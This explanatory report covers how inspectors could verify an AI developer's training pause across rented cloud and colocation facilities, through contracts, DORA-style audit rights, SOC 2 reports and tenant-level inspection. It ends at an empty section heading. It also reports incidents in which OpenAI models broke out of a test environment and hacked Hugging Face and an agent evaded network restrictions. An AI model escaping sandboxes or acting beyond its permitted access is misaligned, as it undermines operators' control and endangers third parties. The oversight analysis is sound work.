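# Inspecting an AI developer's computing clusters in shared cloud and colocation facilities

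## Whose buildings hold a frontier developer's chips, and what would an inspector have to check?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, train those models on very large collections of specialised chips. Two of these developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), own hardly any of the chips they use. They rent the chips from other firms, which often keep them in buildings that belong to a third firm, sometimes alongside unrelated customers' equipment.

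Ownership of the chips and buildings would matter if a developer made a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or scaling models, either immediately or when a stated condition is met. If a government, a competitor or the public wanted more than the developer's word that it was keeping the promise, someone would have to inspect the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own these machines, and they may not have the authority to let inspectors into the buildings that house them.

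### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia, a TPU from Google or a Trainium from Amazon. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training or running one consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers, which accelerators do in bulk. No single chip is fast enough or has enough memory to train a frontier model, so operators connect thousands of chips over a fast network to form a cluster that can work on one task.

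Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who has how much computing capacity. One Trainium2 therefore counts as about two thirds of an H100. These figures are based on theoretical peak speeds, and real performance varies.

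Clusters are used for training, which changes a model's parameters, and for inference, which runs a model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a user's question. The two overlap in reinforcement learning (RL), a widespread form of training in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, so a chip in an RL run may spend much of its time doing the same work it would do for a paying customer. It can also switch between RL and serving customers without anyone touching it.

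A developer that paused training would still use its chips for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 divided about evenly between inference for its roughly one billion users and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than large training runs. An inspector who arrived during a pause would find the chips busy and would have to work out what they were running.

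### Landlord, operator, tenant

A rented cluster usually involves at least three parties. The landlord owns the building and its power connection. The operator runs the chips and assigns them to customers, but need not own the building. The tenant is the customer whose work runs on the chips.

At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the building owners, the cloud operator and the AI developer are different companies. *Neoclouds*, from the industry newsletter measuredai (2026), traces who owns what there. Crusoe built the campus, and in October 2024 it sold 92.3% of the joint venture behind it to the real-estate arm of Blue Owl, an investment company. Oracle took a 15-year lease, supplies and installs the chips, and runs them as part of its cloud. OpenAI uses them. Each of the eight buildings can take up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a single network. Oracle is the legal tenant, but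 the tenant who matters to an inspector checking up on OpenAI is OpenAI, whose name need not appear on the lease. In March 2026 Microsoft signed for 900 megawatts at a second Abilene campus, which should begin to draw power in mid-2027, so the address is no longer OpenAI's alone.

Several companies can stand between the owner of a building and the developer that uses the chips inside it. In Ward County, Texas, the landlord is Ionic Digital, which emerged from a bitcoin miner's bankruptcy. Nscale, a neocloud (one of the newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips), has a ten-and-a-half-year lease on the site and has announced that it will install about 104,000 Nvidia chips there to provide computing to Microsoft. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take over the lease within 30 days, so the operator could change while the chips stay in place. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main computing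 suppliers, could use the chips for its own products or pass them on to a customer, and the landlord would have no particular reason to know which.

Neoclouds generally own few buildings. CoreWeave, the largest company that is solely a neocloud, operates from 49 data centres and leases essentially all of them, measuredai found. Its smaller competitor Fluidstack runs five American sites and owns none. So for much of the rented capacity, the company that knows who the customers are leases the building from another company.

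### Four ways of sharing a site

A "shared facility" may be a building with one customer or a pool of chips that is not physically divided between customers. The table sets out four arrangements. Who controls what depends on each contract, so the third column gives the likely division of control rather than a documented one.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who holds the keys | Who knows which customer uses what |
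|---|---|---|---|
| Whole building leased to one developer, or by an operator on its behalf | Usually the operator, seldom the developer | The operator controls the halls; the landlord may keep access to power and cooling plant | The operator and the developer; the landlord knows the leaseholder and can often guess the rest |
| Separate hall or suite | Usually the operator that leases the hall | The landlord runs the main entrance; the operator controls the hall door | The landlord knows who leases each hall; each operator knows its own customers |
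| Locked cage in a colocation site | The company that rents the cage, which may be a neocloud or the developer itself | The landlord's staff run the entrance and may hold a spare key; the renter controls the cage | The landlord knows the name on each cage contract, but not necessarily whose work runs inside |
| Cloud capacity assigned by software | The cloud operator | The operator, and the landlord if there is one; customers need never enter | The operator, from its scheduling and billing records; each customer knows only its own share |

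Inspection is easiest when a developer occupies a whole building, because the tenant's boundary is also the site's boundary. This arrangement seems to be common among the very largest sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which uses satellite images and permits to track the largest American sites, lists "Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle" and "OpenAI Stargate Abilene", each under a single developer's name. But satellite images show cooling equipment, not contracts, and Epoch AI only presumes that Anthropic is the sole or predominant user of the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for it as part of a programme called Project Rainier. Epoch AI considers Anthropic's exclusive use of a large Amazon site in Mississippi likely but less obvious.

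Halls and cages are features of colocation, in which several companies place their own equipment in one landlord's building and share its power, cooling and network connections. According to Shah and Feldman's *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026), colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity. Most of these sites must therefore be much smaller than Abilene. Shah and Feldman, who are concerned about espionage, point out that contractors swap servers constantly and that keycard doors, cameras and access logs are weak protection against someone with regular access. They add that landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor, and warn that an American company could be training its best models one rack away from a Chinese company's servers. They name no case of this, however, and most of the clusters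 that frontier developers are known to use are far too large for a few racks. The camera footage and access logs would be useful to an inspector if the landlord handed them over.

A "single-tenant" building can still serve dozens of customers if the tenant is a cloud company. Lambda, another neocloud, spent years taking space in other firms' colocation buildings, and EdgeConneX, a data-centre company, is now putting up two single-tenant buildings for it in Chicago and Atlanta. Lambda is the single tenant, but it rents chips to others.

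Cloud capacity may have no physical barrier between customers. The boundary between two customers is an entry in the operator's records, which the operator can change without sending anyone into the building. An ordinary customer might rent by the hour, but measuredai describes frontier developers' contracts as reservations of thousands of connected chips for years at a time, with a delivery date. Such a block has a definite size and often a definite location, which gives an inspector something concrete to check. However, nothing physical prevents the operator from giving the developer more chips from the next row.

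### Who owns and who rents

Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic "own very little of the hardware they use". According to the documentation behind that statement, cloud partners hold virtually all of the two companies' capacity. Epoch's figures for the size of each fleet have wide margins of error, but the ownership claim does not depend on them.

In 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google through 2025, and in 2026 added CoreWeave and SpaceX, which leases it the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. OpenAI has also signed with Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). So CoreWeave, Google and Amazon each have contracts with both developers. If OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not, an inspector at one of these operators could expect to find legitimate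 frontier training still running for Anthropic.

It is also unclear which chips count towards a developer's capacity. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and run the models on their own chips. Epoch estimates that including or excluding these chips changes its figures for the two developers by about 10% to 25%. The developer may have no operational control over the chips and so be unable to use them for research, which makes them less worrying under a promise not to train. But they still run the developer's models, so whoever lists its sites will have to decide whether to include the ones that hold these chips.

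Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, by contrast, are the frontier divisions of companies that own enormous numbers of chips and large sites to house them. The landlord, operator and tenant are therefore mostly the same firm. A government that wanted to inspect Meta's training would deal with one company, which would control access to the sites and hold the records.

The contrast is one of degree. Epoch AI notes that about half of Google's computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including Anthropic. Meta began signing large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025. Meta also uses much of the computing it owns to rank posts and advertisements, which has nothing to do with frontier models. An inspector at a Meta site would still have to distinguish one user of the chips from another, but both would work for Meta,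 which could consent on their behalf.

### What a developer asserts when it says it has paused

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and the pauses give some idea of what an inspector would have to check. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several stoppages that differed in scope. Directly after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let this work resume one workload at a time. It also halted reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When the announcement was published, its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold, and many workloads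 for Astra, a model then in development, were waiting to move to more secure systems.

During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, partly to test the new safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in August that other research and work on customer-facing products also continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies", which seems right. An inspector measuring power use would have learned little about the pause.

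The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and reached a chatbot on the open internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for other holes, according to the statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The pause did not cover less capable models, and the statement did not specify the cutoff.

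The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal inference of the frontier models restarted on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began by OpenAI's count. That count starts the pause on 20 September, the date of the incident, yet by OpenAI's own account it stopped only the one run at first and decided on the wider pause afterwards. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks an outsider relying on its public statements had no reason to think the pause was over.

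Outsiders examined parts of the affair. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to review the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, assessed how the models had behaved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. METR and Redwood also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, and said in October that they had not verified the repairs. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, which paused some training of its own, had also announced a METR review, again of incidents.

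As the reports describe them, none of these reviews tried to establish whether the chips had stopped doing the work OpenAI said they had stopped. The August announcement names nobody outside the company who confirmed that they had stopped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, presents pausing as the company's own decision, within a process that an internal advisory group may review and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees. There is no sign that OpenAI misreported anything, but an outsider would have had little way to tell if it had.

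Both pauses were to last until OpenAI had met a standard. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, approved of this, arguing that a laboratory should get enough time to reach a safety bar rather than a fixed delay, according to The Next Web. That may well be the better policy, but it lets the developer judge whether it has met the standard and so when the pause ends. An inspector who did not know when the promise lapsed could not tell whether a busy cluster was breaking it.

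### The three tasks

Suppose that the parties have settled all this and written down which models and which kinds of work the promise covers, from what hour and until what event. The developer is then making a negative claim about every chip it can use, namely that none of them does forbidden work while the pause lasts. Such work could run in its own name at a site it has declared, in its own name at a site it has kept quiet about, or in somebody else's name. As a sum:

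forbidden work = work at undeclared sites + work in the developer's share of declared sites + work on capacity in another name

The claim is true only if every term is zero, and each term needs a different kind of evidence.

To check for undeclared sites, an inspector needs a complete inventory of the sites where the developer uses accelerators, with the number and type at each. Meta could compile most of it from its own property records. OpenAI would have to draw on contracts with half a dozen suppliers, some of which lease from landlords that OpenAI has never dealt with. The inspector would also want a way to discover any supplier that OpenAI had left out.

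The inspector has to examine the developer's share of each declared site without intruding on other customers. Arms inspectors call this managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets but still let inspectors answer their question. If Anthropic really is the only user at New Carlisle, the limits might need to protect little more than Amazon's chip designs and Anthropic's models. In a colocation hall or a general-purpose cloud, they would have to protect customers who may not know an inspection is taking place.

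The remaining possibility is a capacity shift, in which a developer moves work to chips assigned to another tenant, account or affiliate. This could happen inside a building that the inspector has already visited and passed. One answer is compute accounting, which means checking that a known facility's declared uses account for all of its capacity, whoever the user is.

These tasks conflict because inspecting only one tenant's chips protects the other customers but misses the chips to which that tenant could have moved its work. Inspecting those chips too means examining companies that made no commitments.

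## Who can give an inspector the right to enter a shared facility?

Unless its contract with OpenAI provides otherwise, Oracle, which operates the Abilene site, decides who can enter the halls and who can read the records of which chips went to which customer. OpenAI could hand over its own logs and tell its staff to answer questions, but its invitation alone would not get an inspector into the halls.

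A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so access becomes harder to secure as more companies are involved. Suppose Microsoft used the chips in Ward County, Texas, for OpenAI. OpenAI could obtain a promise of access from Microsoft, but Microsoft would need the same promise from Nscale, and Nscale would need it from Ionic Digital, the landlord. A refusal by any of the three could keep the inspector out. Lawyers would write these promises into the contracts using a flow-down clause, which requires each company to demand from its supplier whatever it has promised its customer.

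### Whose consent an inspector needs

An inspection requires less of the landlord than of the other parties. The landlord must agree to admit a visitor who is neither a customer nor a contractor. The inspector may also want the landlord's access logs, camera footage and meter readings. Those records cover everyone in the building, so a landlord that has promised its tenants confidentiality may have to ask them before sharing the records.

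The operator has to agree to more, because it controls both the machines and the evidence about them. Racks look much the same whoever rents them. To find out which ones OpenAI is using, an inspector needs the operator's scheduling and billing records, and some reason to believe that nobody has altered them. Operators also have their own secrets. Amazon, for instance, might not want an outsider to photograph its Trainium boards. Any operator would also worry that a visitor might leak another customer's information or unplug its equipment.

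The other tenants have not agreed to a pause. Their contracts will typically require the operator to keep their business confidential, which may include how many chips they rent and when. OpenAI cannot release the operator from that duty; only the tenant's consent or a law can. Anthropic is one of the other tenants at CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. If OpenAI were under inspection, Anthropic would have good reason to object to an inspector whom OpenAI had chosen and paid.

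An operator could prepare for this by changing its standard terms so that every new customer allows the operator to disclose a few specified facts to a recognised inspector, such as the size of the customer's allotment and whether the customer has ties to the paused developer. Existing customers would have to agree one by one.

### What a developer could put in its next cloud contract

As far as is publicly known, no frontier developer has negotiated inspection rights of this kind with its suppliers. One that wanted them could ask for the following terms, several of which have counterparts in the contracts of European banks:

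1. A named inspection body may enter any hall that holds the developer's chips, at short notice, and the operator must secure the same right from its landlord and subcontractors.
2. The operator lists the address of every building it uses for the developer, with the number and type of chips there, and reports any change.
3. The operator keeps its scheduling, billing and power records for a fixed period and gives the inspector those that concern the developer and its affiliates.
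4. Where a visit would expose another customer, the operator may offer other evidence, but only evidence that answers the same question.
5. The rights bind whoever takes over the operator's role, as Microsoft might in Ward County if Nscale became insolvent.

Contract terms that allow inspection would spread slowly because developers reserve chips for years at a time. A clause in the next contract wouldn't cover today's capacity unless the operators also agreed to amend existing contracts. The terms would also be easy to undo. If OpenAI and Oracle were the only parties to a contract, they could agree to delete its inspection clause at any time. They could guard against this by giving the inspection body its own right to enforce the clause, which many legal systems allow. Otherwise, a government would have to make the clause compulsory, as the European Union has done for banks.

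### How bank supervisors gained access to the cloud

Banks rented computing on a large scale before today's AI developers did, and their supervisors faced the same problem of inspecting machines in buildings owned by someone else. The closest working precedent is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, which began to apply in January 2025. DORA requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to write certain rights into their contracts with technology suppliers, and it gives EU supervisors direct powers over the most important suppliers.

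Article 30 requires every contract to state the regions or countries where the supplier will provide the service and process the data, according to AFM, the Dutch financial-markets regulator. An inspector looking for chips would need a more precise location, such as an address. If the service supports a "critical or important" function of the customer, the contract must also give the customer, a third party it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", according to Springlex (2022), an online edition of the law. They may copy documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations, and neither the supplier's policies nor its other contracts may obstruct them.

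The same article also provides for a right to agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an inspection affects other clients' rights. On its own, the "unrestricted" wording would leave little room for other customers' confidentiality. Because the alternative must be agreed, a supplier apparently cannot decide alone that a certificate is enough. A recital in the preamble, reproduced in ISO Docs' *Preamble 71 To 80, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, makes the supervisor's right to inspect "subject to the protection of confidential information". At least one reader was puzzled by the combination and asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, about it, calling the "unrestricted" wording "very troublesome".

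Earlier guidance from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, covered audits that could "create a risk for another client's environment". In those cases, a bank could agree on another method that gave "a similar level of assurance", the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Banks also had to warn the cloud provider before using their right to enter, unless an emergency made that impossible.

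This exchange is reasonable for a bank, which wants to know whether its own data and services are safe. Evidence about its own share of the machines can largely answer that. An inspector checking a pause also has to find out whether the developer's work has moved to someone else's share. A certificate about the developer's own racks would not answer that question, so it would not provide similar assurance. The fourth clause above therefore requires any substitute to address the inspector's question.

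Cloud companies also objected, according to Pinsent Masons, that auditors from their many customers would overrun the premises throughout the year, at considerable cost, and that the audits themselves could create security risks. The EBA responded with pooled audits, in which several customers audit their provider together. RPC's *EBA encourages banks to pool their resources for cloud audits* describes guidance of May 2017 that let banks join audits "performed jointly with other clients of the same cloud service provider". The guidance dealt separately with the access that a bank had to secure for its regulators. Under guidelines from 2019, Pinsent Masons noted, banks still had to ensure that they or their auditors, as well as regulators, could physically enter the premises when the outsourced function was critical or important.

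Pooling might suit AI developers better than it suits banks. If OpenAI and Anthropic jointly appointed an inspector at CoreWeave, that person could examine both companies' allotments and check whether OpenAI's work was running on Anthropic's chips, without showing either company the other's records. The inspector still could not examine the allotments of customers outside the pool, and the two developers would have to agree on someone they both trusted.

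### What a SOC 2 report shows

Cloud providers prefer to offer customers a report by an auditor the provider has hired. The best-known kind is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria always include security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests samples to judge whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The company itself writes the description of the system and decides which services and sites it covers.

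If CoreWeave gave an inspector a clean Type 2 report, the inspector might learn that only authorised staff could change which customer had which chips, and that the system logged every change. That would be useful, since the inspector will depend on those logs. But the report would not normally contain the logs, a list of customers with their allotments, or any finding about whether the chips had trained a model. The auditor would not have looked for sites that CoreWeave left out of the description. And a report on the twelve months to June would not cover OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September.

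A SOC 2 report may leave out tests of subcontractors' controls. Under the usual approach, called the carve-out method, the company describes the service that a subcontractor provides and lists the controls it assumes the subcontractor has, but the auditor does not test those controls. Under the inclusive method, the auditor does test them, but the subcontractor must cooperate. A neocloud in a leased building may depend on the landlord for the main entrance, the cameras and the visitor log, so a carve-out report on the neocloud could omit much of the physical evidence an inspector would want. If the landlord has its own SOC 2 report, the inspector would have to read both reports and check that neither company had assumed the other was controlling entry.

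The EBA let banks rely on such reports only if they were satisfied with the auditor and had a contractual right to request that the audit cover other relevant systems or controls. With the same right, a developer could have the operator's auditor test the records that assign chips to customers. This would be a modest change to an existing type of report, and the auditor could test all customers' records without naming any of them to the developer. The operator would still choose and pay the auditor.

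The EBA's recommendations also covered chains of subcontractors, but focused on continuity of service. In the version published by FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, subcontracting must not affect the service, and the bank must be able to move its work to another provider in an orderly way if necessary. An inspector is more concerned with having a right of entry that extends to the last company in the chain.

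### Supervisors with their own right of entry

As well as setting rules for contracts, DORA provides for direct oversight of critical technology providers. On 18 November 2025 the three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designated the first of these providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains the procedure. The authorities collected the registers of technology contracts that every financial firm has to keep, assessed how heavily the sector depended on each provider and how easily firms could replace it, and heard the providers' objections before deciding.

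*ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, by Huertas and Schmidt, gives all 19 names on the list. They include all the hyperscalers that supply OpenAI and Anthropic (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) and two large colocation companies, Equinix and InterXion. CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nscale, Lambda and Fluidstack are not on the list, because a provider qualifies through its importance to European finance, not the number of AI chips it runs. The one group of companies already subject to this kind of supervision therefore excludes the neoclouds.

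One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each designated provider, and it doesn't need a customer's invitation to use its powers. Its officials may enter any business premises, land or property of the provider, according to Springlex's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022). They may also seal premises, books or records, according to Advisera's *Article 39*, which could help prevent an operator from altering its logs during a visit. They can demand documents, open general investigations and issue recommendations, according to Advisera's *Article 35*.

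One limit on this power that would matter in a pause is speed. Under *Guideline 8* (Better Regulation, 2024), the Lead Overseer should give national authorities at least three weeks' notice of who will carry out an inspection, or tell them as soon as possible in an urgent case. The notice goes to regulators, not the provider, but OpenAI's September pause would have ended before an ordinary inspection began.

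Geography limits these powers more strictly. Several of the designated companies are European subsidiaries, and Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited. Article 36 of DORA allows inspections outside the EU only at premises that a provider uses to serve European financial firms, and only if the provider consents and the host country's authorities don't object. A campus in Texas that trains models for OpenAI would probably fail the first condition. Under the US Bank Service Company Act, federal bank regulators can likewise examine only the services that outside companies perform for banks.

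Governments can extend such powers by cooperating. Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* reports that the EU authorities and their British counterparts signed a memorandum on 12 January 2026, agreeing to plan on-site work together and notify each other of inspections at premises in either territory. Britain has a parallel regime for critical suppliers, and Mondaq's *Von Outsourcing zu Infrastruktur* dates new designations under it to 13 July 2026. If several countries agreed to enforce a pause, they would need a similar agreement for sites that one country's developer rents in another.

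The inspections also have a different purpose. ESMA's stated aim is to check that providers manage risk well enough to keep services to financial firms running, so its officials have no obvious reason to ask which customer is training a model. But an AI regulator could copy the sanction. Huertas and Schmidt point out that if a provider persistently refuses to comply, national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of it. A law for AI could likewise forbid frontier developers to rent from any operator that refused inspection, which would give an operator with billions of dollars of chips to rent out a financial reason to allow it.

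DORA already affects AI developers, because a European bank that relies on a frontier model for a critical function must obtain audit and inspection rights from its suppliers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* advises developers to expect more scrutiny after the supervisors' July 2026 statement on frontier AI. The bank's rights concern the service it buys, so they would be a very indirect way to learn what the developer was training.

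### How far the AI agreements reach

Developers began to offer outsiders more access in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. The table compares what the published terms cover with the European Commission's powers over AI models.

| Arrangement | Records of computing use | Physical sites | Cloud suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' open letter, 18 September | Whatever senior risk staff can see | The spaces open to those staff | No duties; exception for third parties' sensitive data |
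| White House Accord, 29 September | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Anthropic's access for METR, 15 October | Perhaps, if its own risk teams can see them | Office space at Anthropic | No mention |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, 16 November | None on OpenAI's published list | Some work inside OpenAI; no mention of data centres | No mention |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Computing used to train a model, as part of its documentation | No right of entry | No duties for a supplier that does not itself provide the model |

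The promises of access began on 12 September, when Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the access of an employee and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Six days later, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. This is a high standard for judging a model, but if Oracle does not let OpenAI's risk staff into its halls, an evaluator with equal access cannot enter either. The signatories also accepted exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties, which could well include an operator's records of its other tenants.

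Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Not knowing the architecture could hamper an inspector, because the usual way to estimate how much computing a training run needed starts from the size of the model.

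Anthropic likened the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison counted against Anthropic, since large banks get whole teams that follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also act under a law and do not need the bank's invitation. When banks moved their systems into other companies' data centres, European legislators wrote DORA to extend oversight to those facilities. METR's access comes only from Anthropic and depends on its consent.

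The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump signed on 29 September with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and a board committee to oversee them all. A developer could satisfy every layer without telling anyone where its chips are. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories chose no common auditor or testing method. Google signed, but the commitments cover a company's own models, not the chips it rents to others. Amazon,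 Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave did not sign.

OpenAI presented its agreements of 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety of AI models, as partly fulfilling the accord. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Both assessments concern how models behave. METR may set its own priorities, but only "within the selected run", according to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.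 An inspector checking a pause would need to know about every run, especially any that OpenAI had not selected.

Critics complained mostly that OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company dismissed him, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI described METR's scope as narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's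 parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but this point comes from OpenAI's footnote.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's decision to admit credible assessors when nobody had forced it to, but judges that the terms fall short of the pledge. That seems a fair verdict on the safety work.

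The rules about staff matter more for checking a pause than the critics had reason to say, because an engineer may know of a cluster that appears on no list. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may meet, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an engineer described a cluster in an Oracle building, these terms would give Apollo no right to go and inspect it.

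Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a company that provides a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. The required documentation includes the computing used to train the model and how long the training took, but nobody could work out from those totals what a particular cluster was doing on a particular day. Neither article gives the Commission a right to enter a data centre, and both are directed at the company that provides the model, so Oracle could refuse to admit the Commission's experts to Abilene without breaching either.

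## How can an inspection be confined to one tenant?

Suppose the contracts allow an inspector to enter a hall where OpenAI rents some of the racks, the tall cabinets that hold servers. The operator's records show which racks are OpenAI's, and the inspector needs to check them without interrupting other customers' machines or exposing their business. The difficulty depends mostly on what separates the customers, which may be a steel fence or a database entry.

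### Where one tenant's area ends

A tenant's area has a physical boundary, such as a wall, and a software boundary, which determines which machines the tenant can control and what those machines can reach over the network. The table shows the usual boundaries for the four ways of sharing a site, based on common engineering practice. A particular building may differ.

| Arrangement | Physical edge | Edge in software | Shared systems that cross the edge |
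|---|---|---|---|
| Whole building | Outer wall or campus fence | The site's own network | Substation, fibre routes, the operator's remote management software |
| Separate hall | Walls and door of the hall | The hall's own network switches, or settings in shared ones | Backup generators, cooling water, the building's network rooms, sometimes a store of spare machines |
| Locked cage | Steel mesh with one door | Switches inside the cage | Power feeds, cooled air, cable trays, the room where tenants connect to outside networks |
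| Cloud capacity assigned by software | None | The operator's assignment records and network settings | All of the above, plus storage, spare machines and the software that assigns chips |

Tenants share power and cooling, but these carry no data, so a developer cannot use them to move work to another tenant's machines. They can help an inspector, since running chips must draw current and give off heat somewhere. The network, storage and management software need closer attention because a developer could use them to send work to another tenant's machines, leave a copy of a model where another account can retrieve it, or obtain more chips.

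An inspection is easy to confine to one tenant if that tenant has a locked cage. An inspector can walk round the cage, count the racks through the mesh and see where cables enter. There are typically two power feeds and a modest number of fibre bundles. The landlord often meters the power for billing and charges for each cable it runs from the cage to another company, so the inspector can check both against records the developer didn't produce. The inspector should still look under a few floor tiles and above the ceiling panels, because the mesh may not extend that far. If a neocloud rents the cage, the mesh does not separate its customers from one another, and the inspector needs the neocloud's own records to identify the developer's machines.

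A tenant's cloud capacity has no physical boundary for an inspector to walk around. In a hall with 200 racks of 72 chips each, a developer might rent 120 racks, while three other customers share 70 and the operator keeps ten spare. Suppose the operator gives the inspector a map of the developer's racks on Monday. On Tuesday one of the developer's servers fails, as servers in large clusters often do, and the management software replaces it with a spare in another row. The map is now wrong, even though nobody has moved a cable or opened a door.

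The operator could make this boundary firmer by putting the developer's racks side by side, listing the serial number of every machine in them, and freezing assignments during a visit except for repairs, which it would log. This would be easier with frontier developers because they reserve machines for long periods. But the operator would lose some freedom to fill idle machines, and the boundary would still depend entirely on the operator to maintain it.

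Storage is harder to divide by tenant because one storage system may spread many customers' files over the same drives. An inspector who removed a drive would take other customers' data with it. In an inspection confined to one tenant, the inspector should only need to see which storage system the developer's racks connect to and how much space on it the operator has assigned to the developer.

### What happened when searches were not confined

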